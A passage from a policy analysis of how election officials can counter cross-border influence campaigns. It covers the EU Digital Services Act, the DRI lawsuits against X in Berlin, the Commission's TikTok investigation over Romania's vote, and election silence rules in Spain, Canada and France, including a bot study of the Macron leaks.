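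For most election cases, geoblocking is therefore the better remedy for officials. It leaves some voters exposed, but officials can also report the accounts for breaking the platform's own rules on fake identities. If the platform agrees, as TikTok did with most of the impersonation accounts reported to it, it can delete them everywhere without any state claiming authority over readers abroad.

### Suing X in Berlin

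Researchers have tried a different route, a private lawsuit in their own country. Democracy Reporting International (DRI) brought its first case against X, over data on Germany's 2025 election, with the German group Society for Civil Rights (GFF). They relied on Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a right to public data.

The Berlin Regional Court at first ordered X to provide the data. GFF's *X Prevents Research on Potential Election Interference* recounts that X objected and asked for several judges to step aside, and that the court granted one of these requests. By the hearing on 13 May the election was long over. The court then lifted its order because the case lacked the urgency German law requires for an interim order, as heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports, and X never had to hand over the data.

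The court did accept that it could hear a claim against a company in Ireland, and GFF's *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025) presents this as an important gain for researchers. However, a different judge at the same court later took the opposite view. On 5 November 2025, DRI asked X for data on the Hungarian election. X refused on 12 December, and DRI sued five days later. On 23 December the judge dismissed its court application, ruling that German courts had no jurisdiction.

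The Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) reversed that decision on 17 February. It relied on the Brussels I Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's courts hear civil cases. A claimant normally sues a company where it is based. In cases of wrongful harm outside a contract, however, the claimant can choose between the place where the harmful act happened and the place where the damage occurs. The court located X's refusal in Ireland and the damage in Berlin, because DRI planned to coordinate the research from its office there. The research concerned an election in Hungary, but that did not change the result.

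The judges ordered X to provide access until 30 June, which covered the April vote and the weeks after it. DRI had also asked them to threaten X with a fine of up to €250,000, but they did not, because German procedure does not provide for such a threat in advance when only the defendant can take the required action.

Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, explain why the choice of court matters. They work for DRI and GFF, so they have an interest in the outcome, but it is hard to dispute that litigation in Ireland is expensive and that few research projects have money set aside for a foreign lawsuit. Most researchers could do little about a refused data request if they could not sue at home, and the Commission found that X accepts only 4.7% of requests.

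The judgment is weaker on where the damage occurred. If a group suffers the harm wherever it coordinates its research, it can influence which court hears the case by choosing where to work. X can fairly object that it might face suits over the same duty in many countries, with different results. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU, and the Berlin judges declined to refer it because the case was urgent. Other German courts usually follow rulings like the Berlin one but are not strictly bound by them.

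A research group in the target state can now argue that its own courts should hear a claim for data, but the judgment gives election authorities no new powers. Officials could still plan for such claims. DRI's second case took two months from lawsuit to order, even with strict deadlines for X from the start, so a group would need to apply to the platform several months before the vote.

### Operators and elections outside the EU

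The Berlin approach would not help much against the operator in the invented case if B is outside the EU, because the Brussels I rule the court used covers defendants based in a member state. The target state's own law may still allow its courts to hear the case, but enforcing a judgment would depend on B's cooperation.

For countries outside the EU, the platform may also be out of reach. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend measures to protect elections in member states, such as teams with local-language expertise and labels on accounts that foreign states control. They do not cover Moldova, an EU candidate that borders Romania. Moldova's regulator cannot use the procedure for national coordinators to ask Ireland's to investigate, and Article 9 does not require a platform even to reply to a Moldovan removal order.

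The EU may still have some basis for acting on a campaign aimed at Moldova. The Digital Services Act protects users who are in the EU, whatever their nationality, and many Moldovans live and vote there. Most Moldovans also speak Romanian, so posts written for them can easily reach people in Romania. The Commission could argue that such a campaign creates a risk inside the EU, but it would have to show effects on people there, and the harm to Moldova's own vote might count for little.

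Otherwise, a country in Moldova's position can rely only on its own law, which is difficult to enforce against a company with no local office, and on the platform's rules. Those rules can help, as when Facebook relied on its own policy to remove the Israeli network that had posed as local in Nigeria and other African countries. But the company decides which networks to look for and how quickly to act, and if the company does nothing, an election authority in Abuja or Chișinău has no equivalent of the Commission to appeal to.

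## Using the Digital Services Act against a platform

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can question how hard a platform looks for foreign networks and can fine a very large online platform that did too little. Outside the EU, platforms largely make that decision themselves. The Act places no duties on a campaign's operator, its client or the people who post, so an official who wants to use it has to build a case about the platform's conduct.

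Targeting the platform has practical advantages. The company has an address and money in the EU, unlike the operator in the invented case. It also controls how its software ranks posts and can stop a campaign from spreading before anyone knows who is behind it. The Act also does not need to make any political message illegal. If 3,000 fake accounts share a true report about a candidate, the report stays lawful, but the platform may still have a duty to deal with the accounts.

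An operator who loses 3,000 accounts can buy replacements for a few hundred dollars, and a fine on the platform costs the operator nothing. A platform can also carry a damaging campaign without breaking the Act if its precautions were reasonable. The official therefore needs to know when someone warned the company, how quickly it replied, and whether its recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, showed the campaign to people who did not follow the accounts.

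### The duties in Articles 34 and 35

Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". A risk can come from the design of the service or from the way people use it, so a company cannot dismiss a campaign just because outsiders ran it. The assessment must cover the recommender system, moderation, advertising and the company's rules. It must also consider inauthentic use and automated exploitation of the service, which is the closest these articles come to a rule on bots.

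Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it has found through "reasonable, proportionate, and effective" measures. The article gives examples, such as testing algorithms, strengthening moderation and cooperating with other platforms, but makes none of them compulsory, so two platforms with the same problem could choose different measures and both comply.

This flexibility makes a breach hard to prove. A regulator can easily check whether a company published a report on time. But to show that a company's precautions against bots were unreasonable, the Commission has to find out what the company knew, what it could have done and what it did, and most of that information is in the company's internal documents.

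An election official can get some of this information earlier. Platforms have to undergo an independent audit every year and then publish a version of their risk assessment. The published version will be months old and may leave out confidential details, but the official can check whether the company considered elections in their country at all.

### The 2024 election guidelines

The Commission adopted election guidelines in April 2024 to explain how it interprets Article 35. The guidelines are recommendations, so a platform may choose other measures, but it must then convince the Commission that they work equally well.

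In the guidelines, the European Commission recommends that platforms have their election measures working at least one to six months before an electoral period and keep them in place for at least one month afterwards. The long lead time is a problem when a government calls an early election. Spain's vote of 29 November 2026 gave platforms 55 days' notice. To meet the six-month end of the range, they would have needed measures working by late May, more than four months before anyone knew the date. Platforms that wait for an announcement will sometimes have less than two months to build an election team, so platforms probably need a basic level of protection all year round.

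The recommendation to label state-controlled accounts clearly and visibly covers accounts controlled by any country, including EU member states, and extends to bodies that foreign states finance indirectly. Labels work for an embassy or a state broadcaster, whose ownership the platform can establish. They do little against Matryoshka, because a platform that could prove who ran those accounts would remove them for deception. Labels may even help such operations a little if users come to assume that unlabelled accounts are independent.

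In its guidelines, the European Commission advises platforms to adopt and enforce rules against inauthentic accounts and botnets, impersonation of candidates, and fake engagement, meaning bought likes, views or followers. Under the guidelines, a botnet can include accounts that people run by hand. An official can therefore report Matryoshka's accounts under these rules without establishing whether software runs them.

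Under the recommendations on ranking, platforms should consider giving users real control over their feeds, testing the recommender system for vulnerability to manipulation, and using transparent methods to make disinformation less prominent. One suggested method is to demote posts that fact-checkers have found false and accounts that have repeatedly spread disinformation. Demotion can limit a campaign's reach, but it won't affect a campaign that amplifies true reports.

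During the campaign, platforms should have a tested emergency procedure that involves senior managers. The Commission suggests that platforms' offices around the world take turns so that someone is always on duty. Afterwards, platforms should review what they did, including how long they took to respond to reports and how many people saw the content they acted on. Those figures would let an official compare platforms and would show some of what counts of accounts and posts leave out.

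### The draft revision of November 2026

Political pressure for stricter guidelines grew after Romania's 2024 election. Twelve governments wrote to the Commission asking it to act on interference from outside the EU, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes toolbox against online electoral interference*. In March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, asked for stricter controls on platforms' algorithms and a stronger role for member states, according to a letter seen by Tar and Bertuzzi (2026, *Macron calls for urgent update of EU digital rules guidance*). The Commission published draft revised guidelines on 10 November 2026 and took comments until 23 November. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* lists five changes.

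On bots, platforms should detect coordinated inauthentic behaviour early and dismantle the networks behind it. This is firmer than the Commission's 2024 text, which recommended timely detection and disruption of manipulation. Deleting one account at a time as complaints come in would fall short, because the operator could keep the rest of the network going.

The proposals on recommender systems go further. The Commission wants platforms to catch suspicious trends while they are still small, check their algorithms for manipulation before each national vote, and record how they change their recommender systems in the six months before polling day. The record may be the most useful. If people suspect that a company changed its algorithm to help a party, an investigator could compare the date of each change with the rise in that party's views. At present the Commission has to ask for such documents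 once the campaign is under way, as it did with X in January 2025.

A company that learns of an early election cannot test its systems six months ahead, but it can keep a permanent record of changes to them, and the same record would serve every country. Some companies will object that they change their ranking software constantly and that an exhaustive log would be useless. The final guidelines could therefore require detail only for changes that affect political content or the detection of manipulation.

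Under the announced changes on AI, platforms should label deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, audio or video), keep the label attached when users share them, and quickly remove illegal deepfakes of candidates. The labelling measure is hardly new, because the 2024 guidelines already included a recommendation that labels survive sharing. The changes also focus on how content looks or sounds. Thousands of accounts that use a language model to write ordinary replies would not produce a deepfake, so an official would have to report them as coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

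Candidates would get dedicated channels for reporting threats, harassment and impersonation, and platforms would have to treat all candidates neutrally. Platforms would also report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days of an election and publish a version of the report. The 2024 guidelines recommend a review but set no deadline. National authorities would receive better information, which would partly meet Macron's request, but the Commission would remain the only body that can enforce Articles 34 and 35.

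The revision came too late for Spain and is also late for France, which elects a president in April 2027. On 19 November, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), the group of national coordinators, expected the Commission to adopt it before the end of the year. The six months before the French vote begin in October 2026, so a platform that waits for the final text will have lost at least two months of the record.

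### From pre-election tests to a fine

An official who suspects a campaign should normally start with the national Digital Services Coordinator, which can bring the platforms together and ask the Commission to assess a very large platform. The steps below run from the informal to the most serious, and the Commission may stop at any of them.

| Step | Who acts | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Round table and tests | The national coordinator invites platforms, the Commission and other authorities | A meeting of a day or less, usually some weeks before the vote |
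| Rapid response system | Fact-checkers and civil society groups report; platforms that have joined the system decide | Runs for the campaign and shortly after it |
| Information request | The Commission asks, and the platform must answer | The Commission sets the deadline |
| Formal proceedings | The Commission investigates | No legal deadline |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission sets out the suspected breach; the platform sees the evidence and replies | At least 14 days for the reply |
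| Commitments, or a decision with a possible fine | The platform offers changes, or the Commission rules against it | No legal deadline |

In a pre-election test, the coordinator presents platforms with invented incidents, such as a fake recording of a candidate the night before the vote, and asks what they would do. Germany held one on 31 January 2025, 23 days before its parliamentary election. A test can reveal a missing contact or an unclear procedure, but it cannot show how a company would handle hundreds of real reports at once.

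EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that Spain's Digital Services Coordinator lacked the powers to press platforms to act around the country's 2026 election. It also reports that one in five of nearly 1,200 election-related TikTok videos spread claims of electoral fraud, and that such videos surged in the final week. Only the Commission can enforce Article 35 against TikTok, but a stronger coordinator could have organised the evidence and put formal questions to companies about their ordinary duties.

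The rapid response system is part of the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, which platforms, fact-checkers and campaign groups have signed voluntarily. During an election, the non-platform members can send urgent reports about posts, accounts or trends directly to the platforms. Each platform judges the reports under its own rules. A report is not a legal order and does not oblige the platform to remove anything.

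Democracy Reporting International used the system to report the 482 fake party and candidate accounts it found in 2025, including those in Germany. Such impersonation is fairly easy to check, but a campaign of accounts posing as ordinary voters would be much harder to report convincingly.

The system also operated for Hungary's election in April 2026, but X did not take part because it had left the code in 2023. Officials should check which platforms participate before relying on the system, because the least cooperative company is the most likely to be missing.

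The Commission can request information before or after it opens formal proceedings. Democracy Reporting International found that the Commission opened no new case about Germany's 2025 election but extended its existing investigation of X amid claims that Elon Musk, X's owner, might change the algorithm to favour the far-right party AfD. On 17 January, the Commission requested internal documents on the recommender system. The deadline was 15 February, eight days before the vote, which left almost no time to analyse the answer and act on it.

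Formal proceedings allow the Commission to inspect premises, interview people and, in urgent cases, impose interim measures if it has initial evidence of a breach and users face serious harm. Interim measures are the only formal step that could plausibly change what voters see before an election. To impose them, the Commission would have to justify intervening in the design of a political feed on incomplete evidence, days before the vote, and it might understandably hesitate.

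If the Commission believes the company broke the Act, it sends preliminary findings. The company can examine the evidence and contest the findings. It can also offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, they become binding and the case on those points ends without a fine. TikTok did this in December 2025 to close a dispute about its public archive of advertisements. If the Commission accepts no commitments, it may adopt a non-compliance decision and fine the company.

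The maximum fine is 6% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. For an invented platform with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

0.06 × €20 billion = €1.2 billion

The fine for giving incorrect or misleading information is capped at 1% of annual turnover, or €200 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. The same company's average daily turnover is about €54.8 million, so its daily penalty could reach about €2.7 million. The Commission considers the gravity and duration of a breach, and an actual fine may be far below the cap.

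### TikTok and Romania's election

The Commission's case against TikTok is the most direct test of the Act against election manipulation. The case began after Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled that round in December.

Romania's audiovisual council complained to the Commission on 26 November. Three days later the Commission held a round table with the platforms and sent TikTok a request for information, according to *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* (Lupu, 2026). On 5 December it ordered the company to preserve data about election risks, and on 17 December, 23 days after the first round of the election, it opened formal proceedings. The proceedings concern how TikTok handles the risk that people will manipulate or automatically exploit its recommender system, and its policies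 on political advertising and paid political content.

Nearly 22 months later there was still no decision. Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026) reports a briefing on 8 October 2026 by Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman. He said that soon after the first round, Romania had sent classified documents describing massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok that bots had amplified. The Commission had to analyse these before opening a case. He said it now has a working framework with TikTok and is asking the company for a considerable amount of evidence. The investigation now also draws on other elections in Europe, which can provide further evidence of how the platform behaves during a vote.

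Adding elections to the Commission's case against TikTok could strengthen it. The same failure in several countries would suggest a defect in TikTok's precautions rather than a single mistake in Romania. But adding elections also gives the Commission a reason to keep the investigation open, since each new election brings more data to collect. Romanian voters could reasonably ask for a finding on Romania first.

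In April 2025, TikTok published a report that it owed as a signatory of the code on disinformation, describing what it had done before the election and its contacts with Romanian and EU authorities. According to Agerpres, TikTok reported removing six covert influence networks in 2024 that specifically targeted Romanian audiences. The reported removals are evidence that TikTok was looking for manipulation and found some. Whether it looked hard enough depends on how much it missed and how far its recommender system had spread the networks' posts before it removed them. TikTok has those figures, and the Commission can require it to hand them over.

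Romania's own authorities have also been criticised. Lupu points out that the country held five elections in 2024 but asked for a round table only after the first round of the presidential vote. Slovakia took part in one on 26 February, before its presidential election. Luxembourg asked on 7 March and again on 7 May, Slovenia on 21 March, Austria on 30 August, and Ireland on 13 November, 16 days before its general election.

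ANCOM, the telecoms regulator that serves as Romania's Digital Services Coordinator, replied that the Act sets out no procedure for such meetings and does not oblige a country to request one. That is correct, and a Commission spokesman likewise told the news agency News.ro that national coordinators organise round tables at their own discretion because elections are a national responsibility. But a voluntary meeting takes little effort, and Romania could have used one to agree who would answer an urgent call.

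It is much less clear whether a round table would have prevented anything. Five other countries held one, but that does not prove the meetings stopped a campaign, and Romania would have needed to know what to ask about. The criticism also does not excuse TikTok. Article 35 requires a platform to protect an election whether or not the government has invited it to a meeting, and the Commission's guidelines recommended that measures be working at least a month beforehand.

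In Romania's case, the Commission told the other national coordinators on 6 December about signs that accounts in other member states had targeted Romanians living abroad. No single country could have investigated all of those accounts, but the Commission could ask one company for data on the whole EU. This is a strength of the Act's central enforcement, although the investigation has been slow.

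### What the fine on X punished

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. It had opened proceedings in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, so the case took about two years.

The fine covered three breaches of transparency duties. X sold its blue checkmark, once a sign that the company had verified a notable person's identity, to anyone, without meaningfully checking who they were. The Commission considered this deceptive. X's archive of advertisements was difficult to use and lacked important information, such as who had paid for an ad. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data they were entitled to.

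All three breaches make cross-border amplification harder to detect. An operator could buy a checkmark to make an invented Spanish journalist look genuine, and researchers would struggle to obtain the data that might expose the account. But the Commission did not fine X for hosting bots, spreading false stories or favouring a party in its recommender system. It kept open the part of the case about illegal content and information manipulation, so the fine does not show that the EU has punished election interference on X.

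The Commission may have finished these points first because they are easier to prove. Anyone can check whether an advertisement's record names the buyer, but deciding whether a company did too little about coordinated accounts requires judging what would have been enough. X has challenged the fine in court.

The closest comparison for a case about a recommender system is another investigation of TikTok. On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings about the "For You" feed, which learns what holds a user's attention and supplies more of it. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns how endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image affect mental health. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly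 challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok had identified some of the problems itself, but the Commission's investigators concluded that it had neither analysed them properly nor set adequate safeguards.

That reasoning would apply fairly easily to elections. The Commission could accept that a company knew about the danger of coordinated accounts and still find its response inadequate. But these findings came almost 33 months after the proceedings began in February 2024. At the same pace, preliminary findings in the Romanian case would arrive around September 2027, and a final decision later.

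### Slow enforcement and lawful speech

Complaints about speed date from the first elections held under the Act. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, warned in 2024 that delays in data access and in guidance on systemic risks made the Act unlikely to protect that year's European Parliament vote. Another issue of EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) referred to the Commission's "understaffed DSA enforcement". An operator needs a campaign to last only a few weeks, whereas the Commission took between seven months and almost three years to reach even preliminary findings in the two finished or partly finished examples above.

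Defenders of the Act can reply that a fine has to survive in court. A company facing a penalty of up to 6% of its turnover will contest weak evidence, and a rushed decision that judges later annul would damage later cases. Companies can also change their behaviour before a decision. An open investigation lets the Commission demand documents about the next election, as it did from X in Germany, and the prospect of a fine gives a company a reason to answer reports through the rapid response system. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, because nobody knows what the companies would have done otherwise.

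The Digital Services Act's formal procedure can deter a platform over several elections, but only the voluntary steps are quick enough to help an official with an election next month. Investigations would be shorter with more staff but would still last longer than a campaign. The most promising remedy for delay is to have the evidence ready beforehand, which is why the proposed record of recommender changes matters.

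Free-expression groups worry that a platform that fears a large fine may decide it is safest to remove or hide anything controversial, including lawful opinions, jokes and true reports. "Negative effects on civic discourse" is also a vague basis for a penalty. York (2026) writes in *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission on the DSA* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19, which campaign for free expression, have long wanted the Act to protect it and to preserve limits on platforms' liability for users' posts. Their comments concern guidelines on trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. If the flaggers are not independent, governments could use them to press for removals.

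The Act does contain protections for speech. Article 34 lists harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, among the systemic risks, so the Commission could in principle fine a platform for removing too much. Platforms must explain their restrictions to users, who can complain to the company and then to an independent dispute body. In its 2024 guidelines, the Commission asks companies to take particular care with parody and satire, and recommends that authorities and platforms report publicly on their contacts about elections. The fine on X did not require anyone to remove posts.

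The Commission describes the draft revision as neutral about content and stresses that it does not ask platforms to delete lawful posts. That leaves room for demotion, which the 2024 guidelines recommend for posts that fact-checkers have found false. A user whose post reaches almost nobody may see little difference between demotion and deletion. Rules about fake accounts and bought engagement pose less risk to speech, because a platform can enforce them without judging whether a political claim is true.

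In October, Regnier said that the Commission does not care who wins elections, but that it would naturally prefer "a European party". The second remark weakened the Commission's claim to neutrality, and a company or a losing candidate could quote it against any decision in the Romanian case.

Platforms may also face uneven pressure. Governments complain loudly when a company misses a foreign influence campaign, while a person whose post was wrongly removed usually complains alone. Independent dispute bodies can take up to 90 days to decide. Spain's election was announced 55 days before the vote, so someone who lost an account at the start of that period might not win the case until after the vote.

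## Applying election silence rules to posts from abroad

Election silence rules ban campaigning, or publishing polls or results, around a vote. Authorities have to enforce them within days or hours, while a case under the Digital Services Act can last for years. Legislators mostly wrote the silence rules when campaigning meant rallies, newspapers and broadcasts, and the state could find almost anyone who broke them. An operator abroad can now reach the same voters and ignore the ban.

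### Campaigning, polls and results

Spain calls the day before an election the *jornada de reflexión*, or day of reflection. Article 53 of its electoral law bans propaganda and campaign events once the official campaign has ended, so that voters can decide without pressure from the parties. On the day of reflection before the 2017 Catalan election, the newspaper *ABC* published an interview with the politician Inés Arrimadas. The People's Party complained, and the following March the Central Electoral Board, Spain's highest election authority, fined the paper's editor €1,000. A court judgment in BOE (2021), Spain's official gazette, describes the case. Spreading propaganda after the campaign ends can also lead to prison, according to *Jornada de reflexión el 28 de noviembre* (Castejón Rico, 2026).

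Article 69.7 of the same law bars news outlets from publishing or circulating opinion polls in the five days before a vote (BOE, 2024). Fines run from €3,000 to €30,000. The ban is meant to stop forecasts from influencing people just before they decide.

Section 329 of the Canada Elections Act used to prohibit anyone from transmitting one district's result to the public in another district where polling stations were still open, with a maximum fine of C$25,000. Canada covers several time zones, so without the ban voters in British Columbia could learn how the Atlantic provinces had voted before casting their own ballots. Legislators feared that this would encourage tactical voting or persuade people to stay at home, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq.

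### Polls and results published in another country

Spain's ban on publishing polls began on 24 November 2026, five days before the general election. The Adelaide Review, an Australian website, was due to publish a daily poll of Spanish voters from that day through the day of reflection (Elia, 2026, *Australia publicará las encuestas electorales del 29N*). GESOP, a Spanish polling firm, did the research, which it could do because the ban covers publishing polls but not conducting them. Only publication had to happen abroad.

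Starting with the Spanish general election of 2008, newspapers in Andorra, the small state between Spain and France, published polls that were forbidden in Spain, sometimes using fruit of different colours to stand for the parties. The Adelaide Review, an Australian site, later published such polls for Spain's municipal elections in 2023 and the Catalan election in 2024.

Spanish law also forbids the country's media to reproduce foreign polls during the ban. But on 25 November the headline of El Español's *PP y PSOE se llevan votos de Vox y Frente Amplio* (2026) reported the main finding of that day's Australian poll, that the two largest parties were taking votes from their smaller rivals and the gap between left and right had not changed. By the day of reflection, the Socialists (PSOE) and the PP were accusing each other of leaking polls, according to Qué!'s *La encuesta prohibida en las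 elecciones del 29-N que esquiva la veda* (2026).

Parties can keep polling throughout, as El Nacional points out, so they know how opinion is moving while many voters don't. The rule is meant to protect voters from influence, but it gives an advantage to the parties trying to influence them. Voters can remove that advantage by searching for the Australian site, but less curious voters will not.

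French law forbids publishing results before the last polling stations close, but Belgian and Swiss media have reported early estimates while some were still open. People in France can read those reports as easily as people in Brussels or Geneva can.

The Canadian ban led to the fullest legal argument about whether such rules are worth having. In the 2000 federal election, Paul Bryan posted the results from 32 Atlantic districts on a web page before voting had ended in the west. After a lower court struck the ban down, Elections Canada, the federal election agency, stopped enforcing it anywhere so that the same rule would apply nationwide, according to the ACE Project, an online reference on running elections. In the 2004 election, the media reported eastern results before western polls closed. An appeal court restored the ban in 2005, and Elections Canada said it would enforce it across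 the country in January 2006.

In *R. v. Bryan (P.C.) et al* (2005), the British Columbia Court of Appeal acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that early results from the east changed votes in the west. It did not think the government needed any, and regarded a delay of two and a half hours as a minor restriction. In *R. v. Bryan* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban on publishing early results. It accepted that the ban limited freedom of expression, but found the limit justified because it gave voters equal access to information, according to ElectionJudgments, a database of election cases.

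The Supreme Court decided the case by a single vote. York University's *R v Bryan* (2007) notes that the dissenting judges raised the effect of new technology, which the majority seemed to dismiss. *The Technology of Political Communication* (2008) also criticised the majority for ignoring how new media work in practice. Social media soon made the problem worse, because anyone in the east with a phone could share results with the whole country. Parliament repealed the ban in 2014.

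A government can still keep results from spreading early without punishing anyone who repeats them, because its own staff count the votes. If they hold back every figure until the last polling station closes, foreign media have much less to report. The government has no similar control over opinion polls or campaign messages.

### The Macron leaks

The best-known release just before an election silence period came in France in 2017. On Friday 5 May, two days before the presidential run-off between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, an anonymous 4chan user published emails and documents taken from Macron's campaign. Campaigning had to stop at midnight. Jack Posobiec, an American far-right activist, shared the link on Twitter, and the WikiLeaks account then shared it too, warning that the documents were unverified.

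Macron's campaign had a few hours to reply and issued a statement just before midnight. The commission overseeing the election campaign asked the media not to repeat the contents of the leak. Neither this request nor the silence rule affected Posobiec in the United States or stopped anyone in France from reading his posts, but the silence rule did prevent Macron's team from arguing its case on the Saturday.

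Ferrara (2017), in *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, studied how the story spread. He searched for 23 terms and collected nearly 17 million election tweets, posted by about two million users between 27 April and 7 May. Almost 350,000 of these, about 2%, used at least one of five hashtags he associated with the leaks. The volume of these leak-related tweets reached nearly 300 a minute between 5 and 6 May, which means much of the activity fell inside the silence period.

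Ferrara trained a statistical model to separate bots from people on thousands of accounts that other researchers had already classified. The model used ten facts about each account, such as how many tweets it had posted, how many followers it had and whether its owner had changed the default profile. He repeatedly trained the model on nine tenths of the examples and tested it on the remaining tenth, and it classified 92% of accounts correctly.

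The model labelled 18,324 of the 99,378 users who had tweeted about the leaks as bots, or about 18%. Bots posted an average of 2.86 tweets each about the leaks, compared with 3.81 for people. By these averages, bots wrote about one in seven of the tweets. Ferrara suggests that they posted less to avoid detection. Bursts of bot activity often came slightly before bursts of human activity. The bots may have helped to start the spread, or they may have reacted faster to the same news.

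The number of bots is less certain than it looks. Suppose the model wrongly labelled 8% of people as bots and missed 8% of bots. Then the true share of bots, *b*, would satisfy:

0.92*b* + 0.08(1 − *b*) = 0.184

This gives a *b* of about 0.124, or roughly 12,300 bots, so about 7,000 of the accounts that the model labelled as bots would be people. The real error rates may differ, but even a good classifier mislabels many people as bots when most of the accounts it examines are human.

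Ferrara also checked the 15 most active suspected bots by hand. Twitter had suspended or restricted nine of them and their owners had deleted four, so he counted 13 as correctly identified. This is weak evidence that they were bots, because people also lose accounts for breaking the rules or delete them when a campaign is over.

Some of the counted accounts may simply have opposed Macron. The hashtags included #MacronGate and #RejoignezMarine ("join Marine"), which people could use without mentioning the leaked documents, and the first tweets in the sample date from 30 April, five days before the leak.

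Ferrara's most useful conclusion for an election official is that most of the people who engaged with the campaign were foreigners already interested in the American far right, and that it barely reached French-speaking Twitter. Tweets about the leaks were mostly in English, and the most common words in the profiles of the users who posted them were "MAGA", Donald Trump's slogan, and "Trump". Language and profile words are only a rough guide to where someone lives or votes, and the study did not cover Facebook or private messages. The French media's restraint may also have limited the campaign's reach, but the data cannot distinguish that effect from a lack of interest among French voters. Macron won with about two thirds of the vote.

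Some of the bots had appeared shortly before the American election of November 2016, posted for about a week and then gone silent until May 2017. Ferrara took this as possible evidence of a market in reusable political bots. If he was right, officials could have collected the account names after the American vote and watched for them before the French one. A silence rule would not have helped them do this, because the accounts could be prepared without breaking French law.

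### Whom authorities have penalised

In 2025 and 2026, no authority appears to have penalized a person or platform abroad for breaking a silence rule. The known cases from those years concern people and parties inside the country holding the election, or posts whose origin the authorities did not publish.

In Spain, El Plural's *De un simple "Salvador" a una entrevista en portada* (2026) reports that the electoral board has penalised Socialist party posts, public officials and a newspaper, and has passed PP advertising to prosecutors. Libertad Digital's *El PP denuncia al 'número dos' de Diana Morant por difundir sondeos* (2026) reports that the PP complained to the board during the 2026 day of reflection, accusing a senior Valencian Socialist, Vicent Mascarell, of spreading disguised polls in messages. The Australian website published its polls in the same week, and neither it nor GESOP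 appears to have faced a penalty.

India has attempted enforcement on a much larger scale. Its rules impose silence for the 48 hours before polling ends, and the Election Commission told all media platforms to comply during the 2026 state elections, SCC Online (2026) reports. Between the announcement of the elections on 15 March and 19 April, the authorities acted on more than 11,000 social media posts and links, according to Business Today (2026). The actions included removals, police complaints and public corrections. The figure covers every kind of election offence, so it doesn't show how often officials enforced the silence rule or whether any of the posts came from abroad.

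Platforms don't reliably enforce silence rules against domestic campaigners either. The Wire reports that during the 2024 election in the Indian state of Jharkhand, Facebook pages linked to the BJP, which governs India nationally, broke the 48-hour silence rule and Meta failed to stop them. The pages supported a well-known party and the election date was public, so Meta had an easier task than it would with disguised foreign accounts.

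A court can also penalise a breach by annulling the election. In Moldova, judges annulled the 2018 mayoral election in Chișinău because of social media posts that broke the silence on election day. ElectionJudgments reports that their reasoning rested mainly on the posts' reach, which was tens of thousands of people, more than the winning margin. The allegations concerned the two sides in the contest, but if courts applied the same test to anonymous accounts, an operator abroad could put an election at risk by posting in support of the likely winner after midnight.

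### The invented case on polling day

In the invented case, polling stations open from 08:00 to 20:00, and the silence lasts from midnight until they close. Each of the operator's 3,000 accounts posts a true newspaper report about a candidate's tax dispute and urges people not to vote for her. The times below are also invented and assume that everyone responds quickly.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
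| 00:30 | The accounts publish 3,000 posts |
| 08:40 | The candidate's team complains to the election authority and supplies links to 60 posts |
| 10:30 | The authority's lawyers decide that the posts count as campaigning and that the rule applies to people who are not candidates |
| 12:30 | The authority sends the platform an order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, with the legal basis, the links and a translation |
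| 16:00 | The platform hides the 60 posts from users in the target state |
| 20:00 | The polls close and the silence ends |

If the posts attract views evenly while the polls are open, the order prevents a third of the views of those 60 posts. They are 2% of the total, so the procedure prevents about 0.7% of the day's views. The authority could list more posts, but it would need more time to find and check them.

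The official would do much better to prepare a report on the accounts before polling day. If the report shows that the accounts are fake and act together, the platform can remove them under its own rules, without anyone deciding what counts as campaigning. Removing all 3,000 accounts at 10:00 would prevent about 83% of the views during polling hours. This would work only if the official had found the network earlier and the platform accepted the evidence.

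Acting this fast increases the risk of mistakes. In *Social Media When Elections Are Close*, McSherry (2026) recounts that on 17 October 2026, during a big push for early voting in the United States, Meta suspended a major political Instagram account for hours and later blamed a mistake. If a platform wrongly hides a voter's post at 16:00 on polling day, the voter has four hours to get it restored before the polls close at 20:00. An order based only on the silence rule should expire at that time, because the post becomes lawful again.

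The operator can also schedule the accounts' last posts for 23:50, before the silence period starts at midnight, and then use likes and bought views to keep them prominent the next day. A ban on new campaign messages may not cover that activity. Here too, the platform's rules on fake engagement are more useful than the silence rule.

### Whether silence rules still have a use

Critics can argue that silence rules now restrict only people at home who obey the law. The editor of the newspaper *ABC* paid a €1,000 fine for publishing an interview with a named politician, while an anonymous operator in another country could send the same message to as many readers without risk. During the silence, a candidate who is attacked online also has less freedom to reply than the accounts have to attack her.

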